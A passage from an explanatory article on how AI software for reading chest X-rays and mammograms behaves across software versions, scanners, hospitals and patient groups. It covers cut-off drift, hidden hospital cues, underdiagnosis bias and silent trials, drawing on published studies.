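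WHO also vets individual medical products through its prequalification scheme. A draft specification from WHO (2024) sets out what a manufacturer of tuberculosis software would have to show. The test images must be independent of the training images and come from at least two of WHO's world regions. They should include patients who differ in race, age, sex, body weight, smoking, HIV, earlier tuberculosis and other illnesses. The manufacturer must compare the software with at least three radiologists as well as with sputum results. It must also state its recommended cut-off and whether that differs between populations or countries, and provide separate evidence for screening and triage.

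The two-region requirement is modest, because a manufacturer could meet it with patients from India and Vietnam and never learn that its product performs poorly in Tanzania.

For a study that selects people with and without tuberculosis separately, the draft recommends at least 760 with the disease and more than 1,500 without it, which is more than either Qin or Scott had. For a study that enrolls people without selecting them by disease status, it recommends more than 3,100 participants for triage and more than 15,350 for screening. Both would include about 310 people with tuberculosis at the assumed prevalences of 10% for triage and 2% for screening.

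That is enough to measure overall sensitivity well, but the draft also calls for enough cases to describe performance in each important group. If 13% of the 310 had HIV, the study would include about 40 people with both tuberculosis and HIV. If the software forwarded 36 of those 40, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval from 76% to 97%.

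## Experiments on equipment, software versions and hidden hospital cues

The tuberculosis studies compare places that differ in patients, machines and medical practice, so they can show that a cut-off fails to transfer but not why. Some researchers have tried to vary one factor at a time. Software is the easiest to isolate, because two versions of a program can score the same X-rays.

### Two versions of one program

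*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared CAD4TB versions 6 and 7 on X-rays of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis according to sputum tests. Version 7 ranked people better, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83. To reach 90% sensitivity, version 6 needed a cut-off of 52 and version 7 needed 21. At those cut-offs, version 6 cleared 55% of the people without tuberculosis and version 7 cleared 65%.

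A clinic gets the full benefit of the better version only if the cut-off changes along with the software. The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for tuberculosis programmes, compares the clearance rate (the share of laboratory tests saved) of the same two versions at three fixed cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, version 6 | Sensitivity, version 7 | Clearance rate, version 6 | Clearance rate, version 7 |
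|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 90% | 30% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 88% | 43% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 85% | 55% | 59% |

If a programme updates the software but keeps its cut-off at 50, it misses 10% of the people with tuberculosis instead of 3%. If a third of the people tested have the disease, the miss share rises from about 3% to 6%. The staff would mostly notice a welcome fall in laboratory work. With a cut-off of 70, the same update would reduce both missed cases and laboratory work.

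These figures closely match those in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which used X-rays of 12,890 people from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In Dhaka, 90% sensitivity required a cut-off of 62 with version 6 and 50 with version 7. The gap between the versions was 12 points there and 31 in southern Africa, so subtracting a fixed number from the old cut-off would not have worked in both places.

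Some updates do not change the score scale. When Qin and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3 of qXR, both had a sensitivity of 93% at a cut-off of 50, and the newer version cleared more people. Other updates shift scores in the opposite direction from CAD4TB's. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested versions 3.1 and 3.9 on 2,708 people screened in the community in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive Xpert Ultra result. The median score rose from 0.35 with version 3.1 to 0.61 with version 3.9, on a scale of 0 to 1.

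| Lunit version | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| 3.9, old cut-off | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9, new cut-off | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

With the old cut-off, the newer version would send 570 more people for a sputum test and find 17 more cases. Sending too many people is safer than missing cases, but it could overwhelm a small laboratory. With a new cut-off, the two versions performed about equally, although the newer one had a significantly higher AUC (0.78 against 0.76). The improvement in ranking was mostly at cut-offs that give 25% to 75% sensitivity, which is too low for screening.

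Codlin and colleagues complain that developers do not tell users when an update changes the scores, so programmes have had to find out themselves. Tuberculosis assays usually get a new name when their performance changes, but software keeps the same one. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports that CAD4TB's previous update, from version 5 to version 6, also required a new cut-off. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, want the authorities to regulate such changes.

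### X-ray machines

Nzimande and colleagues also worked out which cut-off gave 90% sensitivity on each of five types of X-ray machine.

| Machine | People | With tuberculosis | Cut-off, version 6 | Cut-off, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Light | 678 | 69 | 53 | 28 |
| Fujifilm | 542 | 65 | 51 | 29 |
| Innomed, first model | 1,890 | 48 | 54 | 7 |
| Innomed, second model | 2,525 | 89 | 52 | 26 |
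| Sedecal | 889 | 17 | 53 | 39 |

For version 7, the cut-offs range from 7 to 39 across machines, but some of that spread may be due to chance. A cut-off for 90% sensitivity depends on the lowest-scoring tenth of the people with tuberculosis. On the Sedecal machine, that is one or two people out of 17, so different patients could have moved the cut-off a long way.

The machines also served different people. Nzimande and colleagues point out that every South African in the study was X-rayed on the Fujifilm machine and nobody in Lesotho was. The Delft machine was used for 678 people, the same as the number of clinic patients from Lesotho, and the totals for the other three machines add up to exactly the 5,304 participants in Lesotho's national survey. Differences between patients can produce equally large gaps, since version 7 needed a cut-off of 7 for women and 29 for men.

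The cut-offs that gave 70% specificity are statistically more reliable because they depend on hundreds or thousands of people without tuberculosis. For version 7, they were 21, 27 and 33 on the three survey machines. That spread is unlikely to be due to chance, but the machines may have gone to districts with different amounts of lung disease. The manufacturer figures in the study of nine English hospitals have the same weakness. X-raying the same people on two machines would address it directly, but would expose them to radiation twice.

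### A machine upgrade with a date

A cleaner test comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a Kheiron Medical Technologies program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, on stored images from 55,916 women. The images came from five machines of the same make and model. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the vendor's preset cut-off it would have flagged 47.7% of them. The screening service had recalled 5% for further tests.

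The vendor then calculated a local cut-off, and the researchers plotted the share of women forwarded each month. The share jumped on four machines, at a different date on each, and each date matched an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia forwarded 8% to 13% of women a month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and a change in the women or in the season would not have followed four separate upgrade dates. The first human reader recalled roughly the same share of women before and after.

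Using two cut-offs, one for each version of the machine's software, reduced the share forwarded to 13%. Mia would then have forwarded 277 of 303 cancers the service had found, compared with 261 for the first reader. Setting the cut-offs took more than 16,000 screening examinations, plus 35 cancers from one machine because the first batch contained so few from after the upgrade.

This upgrade raised the scores, so the error only created extra work. If an upgrade lowered them, the clearance rate would show that something had changed, but not how many more cancers were being missed. About 8 in 1,000 women had a cancer that screening detected, so a drop in sensitivity from 91% to 70% would mean fewer than two extra misses per 1,000 women, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

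Later British work suggests that such differences are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of the machines in the UK screening programme. Data attached to the image files showed that image-processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses varied, and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's system, first on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services and then on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The data in the live test had shifted enough to require a new cut-off.

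Radiologists may not notice image problems that impair AI. Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated five common quality faults on 80 mammograms, so each patient served as her own comparison. The AI systems' performance declined more than the radiologists', according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*. A hospital therefore cannot assume that software will cope with a new machine just because its staff can read the images without difficulty.

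### How a network learns the hospital

A machine can shift the scores. If its images are recognisable, a neural network can also learn to identify the machine, or the hospital that owns it, and use that as a clue to the diagnosis.

Suppose a developer trains a network on X-rays from two hospitals, and pneumonia is common at one and rare at the other. Every image carries traces of its origin, such as the metal marker staff use to show left and right, or the way the hospital's computers compress the file. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on labelled images. A faint shadow in the lung is hard to detect, while the marker looks much the same on thousands of images and predicts the label fairly well, so the network comes to rely on the marker. When the developer tests the network on new patients from the same two hospitals, the results look excellent because the marker still predicts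 the label. At a third hospital, the marker is missing or unrelated to pneumonia, so it no longer helps the network detect the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained to identify the source of each image was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped, but cropping them out would leave plenty of other clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of 36 patches were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

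The hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicted its diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in the labels of 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because its labels included cases where the report only raised pneumonia as a possibility. The odds of a pneumonia label were therefore about 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai image. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined test set.

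A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.93 on the same set. Its AUC was 0.81 within Mount Sinai and 0.73 within the NIH, about the same as for networks trained at just one hospital, so much of the apparent gain from combining the data must have come from telling the hospitals apart. A buyer who sees a high AUC from a test that pools several hospitals should ask for the AUC within each one.

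Zech and colleagues then varied only how useful the cue was. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
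| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. The figures there fell, but the decline is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana is much better established, and it was negligible only in the balanced set.

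Training on a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers learned afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

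### What a hidden cue does to the cleared cases

The most dangerous cue for a normal-clearing classifier is one it associates with health. Suppose a network has learned to take 10 points off the abnormality score of any image that resembles those from a hospital with healthy patients. A second hospital has sicker patients but uses the same type of machine, so every X-ray there loses 10 points, as if the cut-off had been raised by 10. The miss share rises both for that reason and because disease is more common. If the second hospital's images instead resemble those from a hospital with sick patients, the software forwards nearly everything, which makes it useless rather than dangerous.

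If every image at the new hospital carries the same cue, the ranking of patients is unchanged and a new cut-off can fix the errors. But if the wards and the emergency department use different machines, as at Mount Sinai, two patients with identical lungs get different scores depending on where they had the X-ray, and any single cut-off will be too high for one department or too low for the other. Cues tied to a patient's sex or race can distort the ranking in the same way.

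Some cues come from treatment and exist at nearly every hospital, so a test at a new hospital may not show that a network relies on them. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. It would then do well on stored X-rays, many of which show patients who already have a tube. But in an emergency department, it might miss patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most need attention.

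Zech and colleagues used a standard research network and shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes fine detail and may increase reliance on crude cues. Their results show that a network can learn such cues and still pass the usual tests. They do not show how much commercial products rely on these cues.

### Predicting failure before the move

A hospital can test whether software will fail on a new scanner by running it on labelled images from that scanner, but it may not have enough of them. It can instead alter images from the old scanner until they look as if they came from the new one. Developers have long done this crudely by changing brightness, contrast or sharpness. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) train a second network to make more realistic changes.

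That network learns from images labelled with the type of scanner and the patient's recorded sex, but with no diagnosis. It compresses an X-ray into a description of what is particular to that image, such as the patient's anatomy, then rebuilds the image from that description with a different scanner label. The result should show the same patient as the other scanner would have recorded them, so the original diagnosis can serve as the label. If a classifier does worse on the altered images, it will probably do worse on real images from that scanner.

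Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one group, such as those taken with one manufacturer's scanners. They measured how performance changed on altered images and on real images from the other group. They also ran the test on mammograms, with classifiers that judged breast density.

| What changed | Correlation with the real change | Rank agreement | Best correlation from a simple alteration |
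|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex together, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower than 0.69 |

The altered images were clearly a better guide than simple changes, but the correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 overstate the method's precision. Rank agreement (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs of results that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the scanner experiment, nine classifiers moved to Philips images and generally got worse, while nine moved the other way and generally got better. A method that predicted only those two directions, and ordered the classifiers within each group at random, would have a rank agreement of about 0.53, slightly higher than the actual figure of 0.49. The method therefore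 seems good at identifying a risky scanner, but this experiment gives little sign that it can pick the classifier whose performance will drop least.

Stammel and colleagues also used average precision for the chest X-rays, which is a poor measure of how well a model clears normal images. It depends mainly on whether the highest-scoring images really show pneumonia, while the miss share depends on the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers also matched the real test groups by age and by the share with pneumonia, so the results do not cover a change in prevalence.

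The method could give an early warning without labelled cases from the new scanner, since it needs images from that scanner but no diagnoses. It does not work for a scanner whose images the image-altering network was not trained on, and it does not give a hospital a safe cut-off or an estimate of missed cases. Stammel and colleagues do not claim that it accurately predicts performance in use.

Another proposal is to catch errors one at a time after the software moves to a new site. Many programs can display a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If the map highlights a corner of the image instead of the chest, a radiologist might suspect a hidden cue. But no radiologist sees the map when software clears an X-ray, so another program would have to judge the map.

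Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested that idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks of different designs on NIH images, then ran them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each combination of X-ray and finding. For each decision they checked, they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest and compared this with the network's confidence, mainly the distance between its score and the cut-off.

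Confidence was a modest guide to errors, and the maps added almost nothing. For findings that the network reported as present, confidence alone separated correct decisions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the maps to an error detector fitted at the NIH could have raised its AUC by at most 0.011 at any site, even at the upper ends of the confidence intervals. For one network, the maps made the detector worse in Hanoi, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH, where the detector was fitted, but with fewer in Hanoi.

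There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the maps of this network. Its score for a finding is an average of evidence from different parts of the image, plus a constant. The full map shows the same evidence before averaging, so

average of the map = score − constant.

The map can show where the evidence for a finding is, but it can't independently confirm that the finding is there. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest just as it would for a correct result.

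Confidence was better at detecting missed findings, which matter more for cleared X-rays, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.84. Misses tended to score just below the cut-off. A hospital that can re-read only some of its cleared X-rays will therefore probably find more misses by choosing those just below the cut-off than by choosing at random, although it still needs a random selection to estimate the share of cleared X-rays with missed findings. The maps raised the AUC for detecting misses by up to 0.05 at some sites, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new site.

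A network's confidence cannot show that its cut-off has failed. At Stanford, one network still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) above others with an AUC of 0.83. But at the NIH cut-off, its sensitivity for oedema fell from 42% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, or one of 121 cases. Chapagai and colleagues had chosen their cut-offs to balance false alarms against misses, so even the sensitivity at the NIH was far too low for clearing patients. They conclude that a hospital should use its labelled local cases to reset cut-offs and confidence scores before using any to check heat maps.

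## Which patient groups are wrongly labelled healthy

A neural network that can recognise a hospital from an X-ray can also recognise patient traits such as age, sex and, less reliably, race. If it uses these traits as clues to disease, it may make more errors for some groups than for others, even at the hospital that supplied its training data.

Much of the research on patients wrongly labelled healthy uses networks that predict "no finding", meaning that an X-ray shows none of a list of diseases. Underdiagnosis means giving this label to someone who has a disease. A normal-clearing classifier makes the same error when it clears an abnormal X-ray. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its abnormal X-rays that the network labels "no finding", or 1 minus the network's sensitivity to abnormal X-rays in that group. The papers treat "no finding" as the positive class, so they call this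 a false-positive rate.

### Three public collections of X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, compared underdiagnosis rates in three public collections of chest X-rays: 371,858 from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the NIH. They trained networks on each collection and on all three combined. All three record age and sex, but only the Boston collection records race and insurance. The hospital collected those details only from patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 of its X-rays lack them.

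For each network, the researchers used one cut-off for all patients, chosen to maximise the F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error. Software for clearing X-rays uses much more cautious cut-offs, so the study is a better guide to which groups are at risk than to how often a commercial product would miss disease in them.

In Boston, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were in under-20s who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later trained similar networks on the Boston X-rays and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups (*The limits of fair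 medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*).

The Stanford and combined collections also showed more underdiagnosis in women and younger patients. In the NIH collection, underdiagnosis was highest in men and in people over 80. That may be chance, since only about 1% of the NIH X-rays came from people over 80. The NIH also admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks labelled these groups healthy too often, rather than simply being less accurate for them, which would have increased both kinds of error. The miss share tended to be lower where underdiagnosis was higher. It was lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. Sick teenagers were more likely than sick 70-year-olds to be labelled "no finding", but teenagers with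 that label were less likely to be sick than 70-year-olds with it.

### How one cut-off can produce the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that this design cannot show whether the networks were biased or fair. They argue that groups differ in age and in how often they are ill, so a single cut-off should be expected to give them different error rates. At Stanford, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of those from women under 40.

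Lipton and colleagues proved that prevalence alone does not change sensitivity if the images within each class look the same. But young chests look different from old ones, so a network that recognises young patients can learn that they are usually healthy and lower their scores.

To illustrate the effect, suppose every X-ray looks clear, doubtful or suspicious. In two groups of 1,000 patients each, 1% of abnormal X-rays look clear, 4% doubtful and 95% suspicious. Of the normal X-rays in each group, 40% look clear, 30% doubtful and 30% suspicious. The network separates normal from abnormal X-rays equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.83. It has also learned how common disease is in each group, so its scores are correct probabilities. It labels as healthy every X-ray with less than a 5% chance of being abnormal.

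| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 600 | 100 |
| Chance that a clear-looking X-ray is abnormal | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Chance that a doubtful X-ray is abnormal | 17% | 1.5% |
| Chance that a suspicious X-ray is abnormal | 83% | 26% |
| X-rays cleared | 166 | 635 |
| Misses | 6 | 5 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 1% | 5% |
| Specificity | 40% | 70% |
| Miss share | 3.6% | 0.8% |

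In the younger group, the network labels doubtful X-rays healthy along with the clear ones. That group therefore has five times the older group's underdiagnosis rate, but fewer false alarms and a lower miss share. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern for age. It appears here even though the network ranks the younger group's X-rays no worse than the older group's and every ground-truth label is correct.

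Differences in age and in the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" probably also explain much of the gap in error rates between Black and white patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from Boston in which Black patients were a few years younger on average, and 38% of their X-rays were labelled "no finding", against 31% for white patients. Resampling the test X-rays to correct for such differences reduced the gaps in error rates but did not eliminate them.

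In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), two of whom worked on the original study, again found more underdiagnosis in Black patients than in white patients at a fixed cut-off, but no significant difference in AUC or calibration. The AUC, which measures how well the network ranks patients, was much lower in older patients than in younger ones, so changing the cut-off could not make the network as accurate for older patients.

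### Labels that may be wrong

Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the labels. A program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the researchers used the same kind of labels for training and testing. If doctors overlooked disease in 10 of 100 sick patients from one group, those 10 X-rays would be labelled "no finding". A network that repeated the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score, while one that correctly flagged all 100 patients would appear to raise 10 false alarms. The test can therefore hide a real bias or show one that does not exist. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only way to fix this.

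Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 of the Boston reports that the program had labelled "no finding". The radiologist agreed with the label for only 64.1% of them. Accuracy was lowest for patients over 80 but did not differ significantly by sex or race, so the program's mistakes probably do not explain the racial gap. But the radiologist saw only the reports, and so could not detect disease that the original radiologist had overlooked.

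Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both critiques. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that the researchers accepted points about prevalence, biased training data and the automatic labels. They still maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use.

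They had already argued in their original paper that lower prevalence does not excuse a higher underdiagnosis rate, because the group is still harmed. That seems right. In the table, a sick younger patient is five times as likely to be labelled healthy as a sick older one, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can change a cut-off, but that will not fix a network that learned to classify one group's disease as normal.

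### Fairness at a second hospital

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that treats groups equally at one hospital also does so elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic labels and six training methods. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented groups, while others penalised a network if its internal features revealed which group a patient belonged to. The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

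With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the network missed in Boston differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected networks closed that gap and had a similar AUC.

The corrections did not reliably work outside Boston. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston did not consistently have smaller gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak. The highest correlation was 0.98, for fluid around the lungs compared by age, and the negative ones included −0.50, for pneumothorax compared by sex and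 race.

They also moved a network the other way, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rates for men and women were almost identical. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The researchers chose a new cut-off for each collection, so resetting a shared cut-off evidently does not make the groups' rates equal again.

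A developer with data from only one hospital can improve the chance of a small gap elsewhere by choosing networks whose features reveal least about patients' groups. Across 42 tests on outside data, these networks had smaller gaps on average than networks chosen for their small gap in Boston. However, networks with more equal underdiagnosis rates tended to have less equal calibration, so a score of 5% could mean a different risk in different groups. Glocker and colleagues add that a network may encode race without using it to detect disease, so the encoding alone is not proof of bias.

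### Newer kinds of network

Vision-language models learn by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, so they do not need separate diagnostic labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five collections of X-rays. In the Boston collection, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than other patients. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

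The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. For three findings, its AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.94, comparable to the radiologists' accuracy or better, but its gaps between patient groups were larger than the radiologists' average gap. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this difference. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays as if each were new evidence, so they greatly overstate the certainty.

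In a Spanish X-ray collection, 31 of 48 findings had a gap of more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these figures rest on few cases. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 X-rays. The published interval is 22.5 to 26 points, but the uncertainty with a sample that small should be more than ten points in either direction.

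CheXzero's features identified women with an AUC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt reduced the gaps between groups for "no finding" but not for pneumonia. Compared with a conventional network of similar accuracy, CheXzero had smaller gaps in Boston, whose X-rays it had trained on, and generally larger ones elsewhere. A hospital outside Boston that relied on the Boston results to choose between the two could easily have picked the one with larger gaps for its own patients.

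The choice of cut-off matters more for rare diseases. Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, found that networks can rank rare findings acceptably and still leave most of them below the cut-off. Changing the scoring and the cut-offs together reduced the share of rare findings missed in the Boston data from 87% to 74%, and also helped the worst-off groups by sex, age, race and insurance. A 74% miss rate is still far too high for clearing patients. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) still uses one cut-off per finding for all patients when it compares underdiagnosis rates, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection also applies to the gaps it reports between groups.

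### Clearing only the most confident cases

Selective classification, which a cautious developer might use to avoid these problems, lets the software decide only when it is very confident. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed on five datasets that it can improve average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups.

In one dataset of 156,848 Stanford X-rays, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs. As with pneumothorax, it can learn to rely on a chest tube or another device instead, and then it does badly on patients who have fluid but no device. It can be confident that these patients are healthy because the misleading cue is absent. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence mistakes but not these. On this dataset, accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes rose and sometimes fell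 as the threshold rose and the network decided fewer cases. At every threshold, that group's accuracy was lower than it would have been if the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions had been spread evenly across groups.

The clearest figures come from a language task. When the network was used only on the half of cases where its confidence was highest, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the second-worst group's therefore grew from about 1.5 to 5.

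Jones and colleagues also proved a general result for confidence distributions that are symmetric and have a common bell-like shape. Requiring more confidence raises the network's accuracy in groups where it is right more than half the time, and lowers it in groups where it is wrong more than half the time.

Normal-clearing software makes final decisions only about images whose abnormality scores fall below a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off can never add a miss in any group. But the remaining misses can become more concentrated in one group. Suppose the scores of sick patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 in one group and 2 in another. At a cut-off of 1, the software misses 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. At a cut-off of 0, it misses 0.13% and 2.3%. The gap shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 2, but the second group's risk of being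 missed rises from 7 times the first group's to 17 times. A low overall miss rate is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate in a group whose disease tends to look normal.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with a training method that concentrates on the group with the largest errors. Accuracy in that group then improved as the network decided fewer cases. The method requires developers to know the relevant groups and label them in the training data, which is hard for a group such as patients with fluid but no tube.

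### Separate cut-offs, exclusions and local data

The most direct remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. In the table of two age groups, lowering the younger group's cut-off from 5% to 1% would reduce its misses from 5 to 1 and make both underdiagnosis rates 1%. Radiologists would read 274 more X-rays to find 4 abnormal ones, or one in 69. If they instead read the 166 X-rays that the software clears in the older group, they would find 6 abnormal ones, or one in 28. Equalizing underdiagnosis rates can therefore mean that radiologists find fewer sick patients with the same amount of work.

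That is the main argument for a single risk threshold, which Zhang and colleagues favour. They also found that training methods meant to equalise error rates did so only by making the network worse for every group. They argue that some gaps reflect a harder task, such as reading the X-rays of older people with several illnesses. But a single risk threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates. If doctors have long overlooked disease in one group, the labels will understate its risk and the software will call too many of its patients healthy.

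Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several practical flaws in using separate cut-offs for different patient groups. The hospital needs to know each patient's group, and people do not report race consistently. Small groups give unreliable cut-offs, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. A conformal guarantee of 99% sensitivity requires 99 labelled abnormal cases per cut-off, so combining two sexes with four age bands would require 792 cases, and dividing those groups further by five racial groups would require 3,960. Equalising false alarms as well as misses may be possible only by deliberately making the software worse for some patients.

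Cut-offs by age and sex are easier to defend than cut-offs by race, because hospitals already record both and each group is large. But they cannot correct a poor ranking, as the results for women in the seven-country tuberculosis study showed.

A hospital could instead forward everyone in a group that the software serves badly. This needs no new cut-off, but the hospital gives up any clearances the software would have made in that group. In the nine English hospitals, the software cleared only one X-ray from patients in their eighties, so forwarding that whole age group would have lost one clearance. In the invented example, forwarding all the younger patients would prevent 5 of the 11 misses but lose 79% of the clearances. Forwarding everyone of a particular race or insurance type is harder to justify, since those patients might wait longer for results than others with identical X-rays.

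More local data helps with either remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that no specialised method did better for the worst-off group than balancing the groups in training. The results from Boston and Stanford also mean that a hospital has to measure the gaps on its own patients. It should preferably do this against CT scans or later diagnoses, because more labels from the same reports would repeat the same omissions.

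The miss share is hard to bound for the smallest groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the software clears 20% of that group's X-rays, a hospital must process 30,000 X-rays to collect 300 cleared ones from the group. Finding no misses among those 300 would put an upper bound of 1% on the group's miss share.

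## Silent trials and records from systems in use

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the software on each new X-ray as it arrives but does not show the output to doctors. This is closer to ordinary use than a test on stored images, because the X-rays reflect the hospital's current patients, machines and working habits. Storey and colleagues ran a 12-month silent trial of the commercial program Annalise CXR Enterprise, version 2.38, at five NHS hospital sites.

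The program processed 63,083 X-rays of adults and cleared 12,422 of them (20%). Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97%, its specificity 35% and its NPV 94%. The trial lasted a full year, so it covered every season.

### From 750 disagreements to 31 serious misses

An NPV of 94% means about 6% of the cleared X-rays had a report that counted as abnormal. The trial's headline figure for misses is only 0.05%. Most of the difference comes from two rounds of exclusions and a change of denominator.

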